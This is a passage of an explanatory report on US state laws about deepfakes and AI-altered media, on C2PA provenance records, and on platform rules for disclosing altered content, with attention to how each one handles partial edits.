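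The two sides' experts disagreed about whether correction works. California's expert said that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert cited X's Community Notes, the system that put a "digitally altered" notice under the White House's arrest photograph. The judge held that the state had not shown such alternatives to be inadequate. Neither side had a conclusive case, so the state probably lost this point because it had the burden of proof.

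The injunction protects only the named plaintiffs. Mendez had already struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove reported deepfakes of candidates (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). California appealed in September 2025. The briefs described on *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, deal with AB 2655.

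### The 2026 rewrite

California's legislature responded to the ruling by amending the law with AB 502, which became law and took effect on 19 September 2026, in time for the November election. The Assembly passed an early version 75 to 0 and the final version 61 to 17, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502*. GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026) contains the enrolled text.

| Part of the law | The court's objection | The 2026 text |
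|---|---|---|
| Likely harm to a candidate, or to confidence in the result | Favours flattering fakes; too vague | Content must be "material" to voters' decisions or to public confidence in an election |
| Any recipient may sue | Invites malicious lawsuits | The person depicted, candidates and committees in the election, and election officials may sue |
| Satire needs a label | Burdens the satirist's own expression | No label if a reasonable person would understand that it is satire |
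| Label as large as the biggest text on screen | Can fill the screen | Fixed sizes, such as 4% of a video's shorter side |
| Different rules for candidates, broadcasters and others | Discriminates between speakers | Largely unchanged |

The new materiality test could cover flattering edits. Under the old wording, a candidate whose team replaced a grimace with a calm look, much as in Trump's altered picture of Xi Jinping's arrival, could point out that the edit harmed no one's reputation. Under the new wording, the question is whether the change would matter to voters, and it might if the candidate's composure is a campaign issue. The test is still uncertain because whether a detail matters depends on the voter, much as harm did in the judge's open-borders example.

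AB 502 also shortened the period before an election from 120 days to 30. For content about election officials and voting equipment, the prohibition continues for 38 days after the election, which is until 11 December 2026 for the 3 November vote. The legislature did not change the definition of materially deceptive content or the exclusion for minor modifications. The language that Mendez thought covered too much speech therefore remains, though fewer people can now sue under it. It is also unclear whether his order protects Kohls from the amended text, because the order names AB 2839.

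### Minnesota and Montana

Kohls also sued in Minnesota, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted the Harris video from Elon Musk's account without a label. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend the state's law. The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces much of the opinion.

The court decided that Kohls could not bring his challenge because his own videos were not deep fakes. He had labelled them as parody, so a reasonable person would not take them for real speech. Franson could sue because the same video without the label arguably was a deep fake. The Minnesota definition therefore depends on a file's presentation as well as its content. Judge Mendez, applying a similar reasonable-person test, thought that Kohls's videos fell within California's definition unless they carried the prescribed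 label. The rulings are hard to reconcile, but part of the explanation may be that California's law required specific labelling, which made it harder to treat any other notice as sufficient.

Franson lost anyway because she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for, and the court did not rule on whether the law is constitutional. Her case continues, but the court has held it for possible coordination with a suit by the social network X, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). According to the same page, Minnesota's attorney general submitted an expert's declaration that free speech could not adequately counter deepfakes, but the judge excluded it because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented. Minnesota will need better evidence on this point, since the California case was decided partly on the same question.

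The court has not ruled on the definition in X's challenge either. In July 2025 it paused X's constitutional claims and let the company pursue an argument under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what users post, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December Judge Laura Provinzino found that X lacked standing on the Section 230 claim, partly because of the law's intent requirement, which also makes the law harder to enforce. She noted that X had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes to injure a candidate or influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

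A Montana law requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled in favour of a political action committee accused of breaking it, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. She found the law likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Because the law covers only negative advertisements, it has the same gap as California's old harm test, and a campaign that used AI to fill the empty seats at its own rally would not need a disclaimer.

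## US state disclosure laws for AI tools, property photographs and performers

Some state laws apply to altered media even if the alteration deceives nobody. California requires the maker of an AI editor to put a hidden mark in a retouched photograph, and requires a real estate agent to disclose that furniture in a photograph was added digitally, although most buyers could guess. New York requires a notice on an advertisement that uses a computer-generated model. Each law therefore needs another way to exempt harmless edits, and legislators have chosen quite different ones.

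Laws on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made versions of real people, mostly concern the person's consent rather than labeling. They raise a similar problem, though, because they must define when an edited performance stops being the performer's own.

| Law | Date | What triggers it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | In effect 2 August 2026; rewritten 30 September 2026 | An AI system creates or alters an image, video or recording, beyond eight listed "minor modifications" | Hidden mark from the toolmaker, and a free tool to check for it |
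| California AB 723 | In effect 1 January 2026 | Someone adds, removes or changes things in a picture that advertises property | Notice from the agent, with access to the original |
| California digital replica laws | Enacted 2024; extended September 2026 | A realistic likeness of a real person who did not perform, or whose performance has changed in its fundamental character | Usually consent |
| New York's synthetic performer law | In effect 9 June 2026 | An advertisement contains a realistic digital performer who is no identifiable person | Notice from the advertiser |
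| California SB 1050 | Signed September 2026 | Much the same, including voices in audio advertisements | Notice in the advertisement |

### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. SB 1000 then rewrote the toolmakers' duties and took effect immediately on 30 September, so guides written before October describe rules that have since changed.

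The original text, which AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) reproduces, was unclear about partial edits. A company had to offer users a visible label for content that its system had "created or altered", but the duty to add a hidden mark mentioned only content that the system had "created". If someone had used such a system to add the tears to Nekima Levy Armstrong's face, the company would have had to offer that person a label, which they could decline, but on a strict reading it could have left out the hidden mark. That reading was uncertain, because the mark had to name the system that "created or altered" the content, which suggests that the drafters expected edited files to carry one.

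Under the text of SB 1000 that CalMatters (2026) publishes, a company must mark any image, video or audio that its generative system created or altered, "except by minor modification", where technically feasible. The mark must give the company's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. For the first time, it must also state whether the system created or altered the content. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. SB 1000 also removed the old threshold of one million monthly users, so small developers now have the same duty as Google or Adobe.

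The new field helps with partial edits because a tool that added the tears would have to record "altered", which is more informative than a bare "AI" label, but the mark need not identify the woman's expression as the part that changed. The Act does not define "created" or "altered", and a model that regenerates a whole file from a photograph has, in a sense, done both. The sensible reading is that it altered the photograph. However, a user could upload a snapshot as loose inspiration for a new scene, and it is unclear at what point the output would count as created instead.

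### Eight techniques that need no mark

The Act limits minor modifications to a fixed list of techniques: changes to brightness, contrast or colour; sharpening; saturating; file resizing; scaling; cropping; file format conversion; and "denoising and removal of background noise in audio". Unlike the exclusion in California's election law AB 2839, the definition has no condition about whether the edit changes the content's meaning.

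A toolmaker can apply most of this list without knowing what a picture is for. Removing a speck of dust from a photograph needs a mark, because the model fills a small gap and gap-filling is not on the list. Blurring a child's face needs one too. The European Commission exempts both edits. In the other direction, the Commission requires a mark when a tool changes someone's skin colour, but in California the company could argue that this is just "a change to … color". The chairs of the working group on marking for the EU's code of practice, quoted by the Office of Sen. Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), described the European rules as aligned with California's. For partial edits the two now differ in both directions. (The statute itself gives 2 August as the starting date.)

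Some of the items are also ambiguous. "In audio" may qualify only the removal of background noise, or denoising as well. If it qualifies both, a night photograph that AI has denoised needs a mark. Painting a bruise onto a cheek changes colour, just as recolouring a jacket does. A court would probably refuse to call the bruise minor, but under the definition it could do so only by finding that the tool had added an object.

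The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill on condition of changes, objected to the minor-modification category as "a term defined by a listing of editing techniques", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The objection is serious because the technique used is often a poor guide to whether an edit changes an image's meaning. For example, cropping out a person who contradicts the caption needs no mark, but removing a speck of dust does.

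The best defence of the list is that toolmakers don't have to guess how a picture will later be used, as they do under the EU exemption, and that an unnecessary hidden mark does users little harm unless a platform turns it into a notice. This is persuasive for edits like dust removal, where the law requires too many marks, but less so for the edits it misses, because those files carry no trace of the tool. Legislators could have narrowed the gap by exempting colour and brightness changes only when the tool applies them evenly across the picture, so that a darkened face in an otherwise normal photograph would need a mark.

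### Hidden marks, assistive voices and the dropped visible label

SB 1000 also ended the duty to offer users a visible label, which had been in force for about eight weeks. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy replied that a visible label is still the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from. Removing the label makes little difference to deceptive edits, because it was optional and anyone who wanted to mislead would have declined it.

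Becker's worry about binary signals applies well to partial edits, and also to California's own plan. The committee's analysis summarises the state's approach as labelling AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real" and displaying the labels online. An arrest photograph with invented tears fits neither label. The analysis also describes how someone can discredit a genuine picture by running it through an AI system that returns it unchanged except for a watermark. If the system regenerates the file in the process, the company may be right to mark it as altered, but a viewer would still wrongly conclude that the picture is fake.

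Disability Rights California warned that marking the speech of people who use synthetic voices could misrepresent their own words as synthetic and reveal a disability. The legislature exempted systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. After that, the mark must record whether the system is assistive. This makes it clearer that the words are the person's own, but it also makes the disability easier to detect, since anyone with the free checking tool could read the mark.

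### Platforms and cameras

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, such as C2PA. They must tell users when the data reliably indicates that an AI system generated or "substantially altered" the content, or that a camera captured it. They must also let users inspect the data and, where technically feasible, must not knowingly remove it.

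The Act does not define "substantially altered", and SB 1000 did not change the phrase. A toolmaker has to mark a photograph even if its tool only removed a dust spot, but a platform has to tell users only about substantial changes, and the mandatory mark does not record how large the change was. A cautious platform will show a notice for every file marked "altered". Another could argue that the mark does not reliably indicate a substantial alteration, and show nothing until a user asks to inspect the data.

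Excessive caution should do less harm in California than in China, where a platform that finds the standard metadata must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. California requires the platform to show that provenance data exists and which system or camera produced the content, so a carefully designed interface could present a retouched photograph as a camera picture that an AI tool later changed.

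That depends on the camera's record surviving. From 1 January 2028, manufacturers must design new cameras, phones and voice recorders for sale in the state to embed a hidden record by default, where this is feasible and standards allow it. But the ban on stripping data applies to platforms, and nothing in the section on toolmakers requires an AI editing tool to preserve the camera's record when it adds its own mark. Without that record, the viewer loses the evidence that the scene began as a photograph.

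### Property photographs

According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 723* (2025), the law applies only to real estate brokers and salespeople, and anyone acting for them, who advertise property with a digitally altered image. It does not apply to owners who sell without an agent. The law covers images altered with editing software or AI to add, remove or change elements such as furniture, appliances, flooring, walls, paint colour, landscaping, utility poles, neighbouring buildings or the view from a window.

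The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) lists the edits to property photographs that agents need not disclose: lighting, sharpening, white balance, colour correction, angle, straightening, cropping, exposure and other common adjustments "that do not change the representation of the real property". For any other alteration, the agent must put a reasonably conspicuous statement on or near the image and give buyers a link or QR code to the unaltered version. Failure to disclose is a criminal offence, according to the Beverly Hills Courier's *California’s New Disclosure Rule for Digitally Altered Real Estate Marketing* (2025).

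California's two laws can treat the same edit differently. If an AI tool turns a stained yellow wall white, the toolmaker might treat this as a colour change that needs no hidden mark, but the agent must disclose it because the wall is part of what is for sale. Removing dust specks from a photo needs a hidden mark from the toolmaker but probably no notice from the agent, because a speck on the lens is not part of the house.

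Legislators could write such a list because a property photograph has a limited subject and a purpose everyone knows. It shows one property, which stands still and which the buyer can visit. Buyers care mostly about physical features that have names. The agent, unlike a toolmaker, also decides how to use the picture and can usually get the original. No similar list would work for news photographs, where the important detail might be a face in one picture and an empty chair in the next.

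Very different edits on the list still get the same disclosure sentence. A digital sofa in an empty bedroom misleads hardly anyone, while erasing a pylon behind the garden could cost the buyer a good deal of money. Buyers who see the sentence on every staged bedroom may stop reading it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that the California Association of Realtors opposed the bill. The law does not need to rank the edits, because buyers who follow the link can see at once whether the change was a sofa or a pylon. If buyers do follow it, the link works better than any label wording could.

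The list of edits that need no disclosure also has a gap, because a photographer can crop out a motorway or choose an angle that makes a small room look spacious. It isn't clear whether the condition that edits must not change how the property is represented applies to every item on the list or only to the "other" adjustments at the end. The broader reading suits the law's purpose better, and an agent would be wise to assume it.

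### When a real performance becomes a replica

California defines a digital replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as someone's voice or likeness, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1111. The definition applies only if the person did not perform or appear, or if they did but "the fundamental character of the performance or appearance has been materially altered". It excludes remixing, mastering and digital remastering that the copyright holder has authorised.

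The state uses this definition for the likenesses of dead personalities and, according to Proskauer, for performers' contracts. SB 1111, signed in September 2026, extended it to the general law against using someone's likeness without consent and to false impersonation. New York's law on dead performers uses nearly the same wording and also excludes remastering.

The threshold matters most where a performer has already given some consent. In California, an advertiser who uses a stranger's photograph without permission may already owe damages, whether or not the photograph was edited, because the older law covers photographs in general. An actor who has signed up for a film has agreed to be filmed, but it is unclear which later changes that agreement covers. Removing hiss from the soundtrack does not change the performance. Replacing a grieving expression with a smirk in the climactic scene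 probably alters the performance's fundamental character, although the change affects only a few seconds and a small part of the frame.

Both "fundamental" and "materially" are vague, and together they set a high bar. For example, a spokesperson might record a minute of cautious praise, and an editor might use a voice model to delete the word "not" from one sentence. The voice, the delivery and the other fifty-nine seconds would still be genuine. The advertiser's lawyer could argue that the edit changed only the content of the performance and left its character intact, even though the changed content is what would mislead anyone who relied on it.

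These laws protect a performer's control over their work and likeness, and were not designed to protect audiences from false statements. Defamation and false advertising law cover edits that reverse a sentence's meaning, and a contract can list the permitted changes in advance. This division is fair to famous actors with agents, but less so to an unknown voice artist who signs whatever the studio sends. The remastering exclusion also favours studios, since the copyright holder who authorises the work is often the studio and not the person on screen.

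### Performers who do not exist

New York's synthetic performer law covers realistic human figures whom nobody can identify. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the presence of such a figure triggers the duty to disclose, whether or not the ad makes a misleading claim. The duty applies only if the advertiser actually knows that the figure is there. Penalties are $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*.

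New York's definition of a synthetic performer covers an asset "created, reproduced, or modified by computer" with generative AI or a software algorithm (New York State Senate, 2025). The word "modified" brings in some partial edits. A shop that photographs a model in a jacket and replaces her face with an invented one may have made a synthetic performer, even though the body and the jacket are real. No notice is necessary if the synthetic performer serves only to translate a human performer's language (Kilpatrick, 2025), an exception that would help an advertiser that redraws an actor's mouth for a Spanish version.

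California's SB 1050 is narrower than New York's law in some respects and wider in others. It applies only if generative AI made the figure, at least "in part", and the figure features prominently. It also covers audio-only advertisements, which New York's law does not, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

Critics ask why an invented model needs a notice when an actor does not. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* notes that California does not make advertisers disclose that the people in their advertisements are actors, and proposes requiring disclosure only where a synthetic figure poses as a real customer. If deception is the only concern, this is hard to answer, because people don't buy shampoo believing that the woman in the advertisement uses it. But the actors' union SAG-AFTRA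 backed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom described it partly as a way of protecting workers, according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). A notice that makes synthetic models slightly less attractive to advertisers serves that aim even if it corrects no false belief. The statute's stated purpose is to prevent deception, which leaves it more exposed to the industry's complaint about burdens on commercial speech.

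Many ordinary edits to real people fall between the two kinds of law. If a clothing company uses AI to slim a model's waist, she remains recognisable, so she is not a synthetic performer. Her pose and expression are the same, so the fundamental character of her appearance has probably not changed and she is not a digital replica either. The advertisement needs no notice under these laws, although the edit may mislead customers about how the trousers fit. If the company swapped only her face, it might need a notice. A customer misled by the slimmed waist would have to rely on California's older ban on misleading advertising and show that the picture was deceptive.

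## How C2PA records describe an edit

The laws described so far make a toolmaker, publisher or court decide whether an edit matters. The C2PA coalition's voluntary standard instead gives software a common vocabulary for recording what it did to a file, and leaves whoever reads the record later to judge what the edit means. C2PA notes in its explainer that its records involve no judgement about whether the information in them is true. Checking software can establish only that a record is intact, that it belongs to the file and that its signer is on a list of trusted signers.

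Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021 (C2PA, 2026). Its technology is publicly called Content Credentials. The specification changes often, with version 2.2 released in May 2025 and version 2.3 in January 2026. *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (C2PA, 2026), a white paper dated 30 July, is based on version 2.4 and includes worked examples of AI edits.

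### Manifests, assertions and actions

An assertion is a single statement about a file, such as which camera took the picture. Software collects assertions into a claim and signs it with a secret cryptographic key, producing a package called a manifest. The manifest also contains a hash, a short code that the software calculates from the file's data. If someone later changes one pixel, the hash no longer matches, and if someone changes an assertion, the signature check fails.

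*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA standard, finds that the specification's only security claims are that software can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain parts of the file. Version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), lets software leave out of the hash only the record itself, padding and metadata such as a user name or the picture's rotation. The hash therefore protects the pixels, but not necessarily the date or caption stored beside them.

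A signature doesn't make a statement true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded.

An action is one entry in an assertion that lists what happened to the file. Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* defines 26 current general-purpose actions, and companies may add their own. The white paper on version 2.4 still uses the main ones.

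| Action | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The first making of a file | A camera takes a photograph, or a model generates one |
| Opened | An existing file opened for editing | An editor loads the camera's photograph |
| Placed | Another piece of media added to the file | A user pastes an AI-made car into a street scene |
| Edited | General changes of an "editorial" kind | A model fills the gap left by a removed tree |
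| Enhanced | "Non-editorial" treatment such as noise reduction or sharpening | An audio tool removes hiss |
| Adjusted colour | Changes to tone, saturation and so on | A user brightens a dark room |
| Cropped | Areas cropped out | A user cuts off the left edge |
| Deleted | Areas of the content deleted | A user cuts out a background |
| Removed | A component taken out again | A user takes out a logo placed earlier |
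| Drawing | Changes made with brushes or an eraser | An artist paints tears by hand |

In a C2PA record, "removed" means that a separate piece of media, listed as a component in an earlier manifest, was taken out. Software that erases a passer-by from a single photograph would normally record the change as "edited".

The first action in a C2PA record must be either "created" or "opened". "Opened" means the file began as an existing file, which is useful for describing partial edits. The two actions also fit California's new requirement that toolmakers state whether their system created or altered a file.

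The vocabulary also covers edits made without AI, such as the hand-painted tears that the EU's deep fake rule and China's labelling rules leave out.

### Editorial and non-editorial changes

C2PA's closest equivalent to separating enhancement from fabrication is its distinction between editorial and non-editorial changes. The general editorial action is "edited". Non-editorial actions include "enhanced" and two technical actions, one for repackaging a file and one for re-encoding it.

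Most other actions, including cropping and colour adjustment, have neither label, although cropping out a person can reverse what a picture conveys. A newspaper that wanted to accept non-editorial changes automatically would have to write its own rules for cropping and colour adjustment.

The labels also depend more on the kind of tool used than on its effect. If an AI noise remover erases a faint figure from a dark doorway, the software may well record the edit as "enhanced", because noise reduction is the specification's first example of that action. From that label, a reader learns the tool's intended purpose but not that it removed the figure.

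### Recording which part changed

An action can include a field called "changes", which gives the location of the edit. This field held plain text in the first version of the actions list. In the second version it holds coordinates, so software can describe a rectangle, circle or polygon in a picture, or a stretch of time in a recording.

In one of the white paper's examples, a model removes a tree from the background of a photograph. The record marks a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, about 1.3% of a 12-megapixel picture, and includes a note that the original content was a tree. In another example, the record marks one speaker's face between seconds 32.5 and 47 of a video as an AI replacement. None of the marking duties in the EU, China, India or California requires this much detail.

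However, C2PA only recommends this field, and tools that do not work within defined regions can leave it out. An editor that regenerates the whole picture from a written instruction is a likely example. It could record the area the user meant to change, but the record would then miss any accidental changes elsewhere. In the White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a rectangle around her face would have shown viewers where to look for the tears, but it would not have marked any darker skin outside it.

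The record can also hold the prompt that the user typed. This may be the most useful entry for judging how an edit changed the meaning, since an instruction to make a woman cry is hard to misinterpret. But the prompt is optional, the white paper warns that it may contain personal data, and anyone who wants to deceive has a good reason to omit it. A newer assertion about the AI model has fields for the model's name and the degree of human oversight, but these don't measure the extent of the edit.

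### Digital source types

An action describes what someone did, and a digital source type describes where the material came from. C2PA takes most of its source type codes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains technical standards for news organisations. The first two definitions in this table come from IPTC (2024), and those for generative AI come from the white paper.

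| Source type | Code | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Digital capture | digitalCapture | A camera or recorder captured it from real life |
| Multi-frame computational capture | computationalCapture | A device captured several frames from real life and merged them automatically |
| Human edits | humanEdits | A person made the change |
| Algorithmically-altered media | algorithmicallyEnhanced | An algorithm altered the material |
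| Fully AI-generated | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A trained model made all of it, without existing media as a main input |
| Composite with AI | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model augmented, corrected or enhanced existing material |
| Synthetic composite | compositeSynthetic | A mix of several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |

The second row covers ordinary phone photographs so that they don't look edited, because a phone that combines several exposures in the dark is still capturing a real scene. A Google Best Take portrait arguably fits the same row, since every face comes from a real frame.

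The fourth row shows how unsettled the vocabulary is. IPTC's *NewsCodes Concept* (2022) names the entry "Algorithmically-altered media", but its code is "algorithmicallyEnhanced", so the same entry uses two words that a reader would want to keep apart.

The composite code dates from 26 July 2023, according to IPTC's *NewsCodes Concept* (2023). IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting* explains that the synthetic composite code, which was a year older, was not specific enough for pictures in which a model had filled a region or extended the frame. The new code was meant for these partial edits and separates them from wholly generated pictures, but it does not show how much an edit changed. It applies to both a removed dust speck and a replaced face if a generative model made the change.

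Older files contain outdated names. C2PA has deprecated the action "color_adjustments" in favour of "adjustedColor", so software that reads archives must recognise both. An earlier IPTC code covered only "minor" human edits, while C2PA's current examples use "humanEdits", a name that does not specify the size of the change.

### One photograph, from camera to export

Suppose a camera and an editing program both support C2PA. A photographer takes a picture of a street, brightens it, removes one object with generative fill and exports the result.

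| Step | What the software writes | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The camera takes the picture | "Created", with the source type for digital capture; the camera's signature and hash | A device holding this signer's key produced the original file |
| The editor opens it | "Opened", with a link to the camera's file and the result of checking its record | The picture began as that camera file |
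| The user brightens it | "Adjusted colour", perhaps with the source type for human edits | The tone changed, by an unknown amount |
| Generative fill removes the object | "Edited", with the composite code; if the maker chooses, a region and a description | A model changed something; where and what only if the optional fields are there |
| The user exports the file | A new hash and signature covering the editor's list of actions | The picture has not changed since the editor signed it |

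The compulsory entries alone do not show whether an edit removed a litter bin or a witness. A reader usually cannot compare the two versions either, because the record does not normally contain the full original. It may contain a thumbnail, a small preview of the file the editor opened, which could reveal that a person was removed more quickly than any code in the record.

The list of actions may also be incomplete. Version 2.2 has a field where software can declare that the list is complete. If the field is absent or set to false, readers may assume that unlisted changes took place. The specification doesn't set the order of the actions after the first, and the time attached to each is unverified, so a list with "adjusted colour" above "edited" is weak evidence of which came first.

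Software can include "gathered" assertions in a manifest, such as text a user typed, without attributing them to the signer, according to *Writing assertions and actions*, developer documentation from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard. A note reading "removed litter bin" could be a gathered assertion.

### How products choose the codes

Products differ in when they write a record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names Leica's M11-P, from October 2023, as the first consumer camera with the technology built in. Google's Pixel 10 phones, launched in 2025, sign the photographs taken with their camera app. Samsung's Galaxy S25, from the same year, initially wrote records only for pictures that its AI tools had made or edited. A record on a Samsung picture therefore suggested that AI was involved, while a record on a Pixel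 picture suggested that it came from a camera, and a reader had to open the record to learn more.

Adobe's Creative Cloud programs write C2PA records. The New York Times warned about Photoshop 2027 metadata that a photographer might not notice, which suggests that the program's designers often decide how an edit is recorded.

When software does write a record, its maker also picks the code. C2PA's implementation guidance tells developers to choose the action that most closely matches the edit. For a model that fills part of a picture, C2PA permits either "edited" or "placed", with the composite code. (The guidance prints that code with an extra letter, as "compositedWith…", which is not the spelling on IPTC's list, so a developer who copied it might write a value that other software fails to recognise.)

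The white paper's examples add to the confusion. The photograph with the missing tree gets the composite code. In another example, a model enhances an existing file and the record gets the code for fully AI-generated media, even though the paper reserves that code for material made without existing media as a main input. Perhaps a code attached to an action describes only the pixels that the action added. That reading fits the paper's example of an AI-made picture placed in a larger one, but not the definition. The paper describes itself as guidance, so a company could reasonably follow either example.

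The difference matters to software that sorts files by their codes. An AI noise remover that followed the "enhanced" example would record a mild action alongside the strongest AI source type available. A program that read only the action would treat a denoised family photograph as harmless, while one that read only the source type would treat it as wholly synthetic. Some software already reads these codes. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Extracts Composite Images With Trained Algorithmic Media Types* (2024) reported in July 2024 that Google Search had begun to extract the composite code from images.

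Sometimes the user chooses the source type. A command-line signing tool added this option in May 2026 for files signed as new creations, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Changelog* (2026). Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.79.5*, an open-source library for the standard, requires the value to come from the official lists. That keeps out invented codes, but a photographer could still choose the wrong official one.

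C2PA records are also harder to interpret when companies define their own actions. In its explainer, C2PA imagines a law that makes influencers disclose edits to a body's size, shape or skin, and suggests that software could help them comply by recording each action. None of the standard actions is specific to the body, so software might record a slimmed waist as "edited", as "filtered" or under a name the company invented. The specification's examples include fictional actions called "beauty-filter" and "all-smiles". A regulator's software could not interpret such names unless the company had explained them.

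### Records that disappear, and the defenders' reply

Even a carefully made record may not reach the viewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the record from the file. Some removals are deliberate and lawful. C2PA's guidance advises against replacing a record, but accepts that a publisher may want to remove the capture and editing details and leave only its own publishing information.

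An edit can also happen between two recorded steps. Suppose someone adds tears to a signed photograph in a program that writes no record, then opens the result in one that does. The camera's hash no longer matches the picture, and the second program should include that failed check in its new record. A reader would learn that the picture had changed, but not how. The explainer argues that the later signer implicitly vouches for an unrecorded change like this, or a crop. This is fair for a news agency that signs pictures its own editors have inspected, but much weaker for an app that signs whatever its users open.

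Supporters of the standard concede much of this. Paquin (2025), in *Where are you from*, compares a record to a clothing label, which people can remove, omit or fake. The supporters' main remedy for lost records is to put an invisible watermark in the picture and keep a copy of the record online. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes how software reads an identifier from the watermark and uses it to look up the stored copy. If there is no watermark, the software can search for a picture with a similar visual fingerprint. These matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person check them.

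This helps particularly with partial edits. If someone took a watermarked arrest photograph, added tears and stripped the record, the watermark might survive and lead back to a stored copy of the earlier record, whose thumbnail would show a calm face. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes more generally that a conflict between watermark and signed history gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate. But this works only if a copy was stored, which is optional, and if someone checks.

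Supporters point to the C2PA Conformance Program, which certifies products, as a solution to inconsistent codes. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the program ensures that implementations behave consistently. It can catch software that breaks the specification, but it is less clear how it could make two products describe the removal of the same bystander in the same way, since C2PA's own guidance allows more than one description.

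Critics also worry about files that never had a record. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kaye and Dixon warn that the lack of one can lower trust in a file. C2PA says it does not intend to create two classes of media, and its explainer answers whether to distrust unsigned files with "Maybe". That answer is honest but of limited help to photographers whose older cameras cannot sign files.

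The defenders' best argument is that a record of edits can serve readers with different standards. A picture agency can reject every generative fill while a travel magazine accepts a removed lamp post, and the software doesn't have to be designed around either policy. This works for professionals who open the full record. Version 2.3 describes four levels of display: a sign that a record exists, a summary, a detailed view and a forensic tool. Most viewers will see only the sign or the summary, and whoever designs the display decides which details to include. When Meta began labelling photographs in 2024, partly on the basis of these codes, it made the judgement that C2PA had left to the reader.

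## Platform rules on realistic altered content

Platform rules apply to people whom the EU's labelling duty does not cover, such as someone who posts an altered holiday video for fun. A platform can remove the post or account of anyone who breaks its rules. The rules are company policy, so a company can change them at any time, as YouTube and TikTok both did in 2026.

YouTube, TikTok and Meta (which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads) require uploaders to disclose realistic altered content. X does not, but it bans some deceptive media.

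| | YouTube | Meta | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Wording of May 2026 | Current help page | 24 September 2026 | April 2025 |
| Uploader's duty | Disclose realistic content that AI made or meaningfully altered | Label realistic video and audio | Label realistic people or scenes if AI or significant editing was involved | None to label; must not post harmful deceptive media |
| No label needed | Beauty filters, colour changes, background blur, sharpening, repair | Photographs and other images; cartoon-like video | Colour correction, cropping, makeup filters, minor clean-ups | Not applicable |
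| Real place or event altered | Disclose, unless the edit is minor | Label if it is realistic video | Label if the change misleads; some fakes banned outright | Banned if it fundamentally changes the meaning and risks serious harm or confusion |
| Does the rule require AI? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Labels added by the platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

### YouTube

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose AI content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never occurred. Creators must also disclose AI-made music if it is the main focus of the video.

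In April 2026, YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* still covered changes made with any audio, video or image editing tool. *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026*, by the small video production firm MiniMatters, compares the old and new upload questions. The old form asked whether any of three descriptions fitted the video, while the new one asks whether AI was used to generate or edit it in any of those ways. An effects artist who adds flames by hand to footage of a real hotel had to disclose this in April and no longer has to. The new question is probably easier to answer, but YouTube's rule now misses edits made without AI, as the EU's definition of a deep fake already did.

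YouTube does not require creators to disclose minor edits, which it defines as "primarily aesthetic" changes that could not mislead a viewer about "what actually happened". Its examples include upscaling and dubbing with a clone of the creator's own voice.

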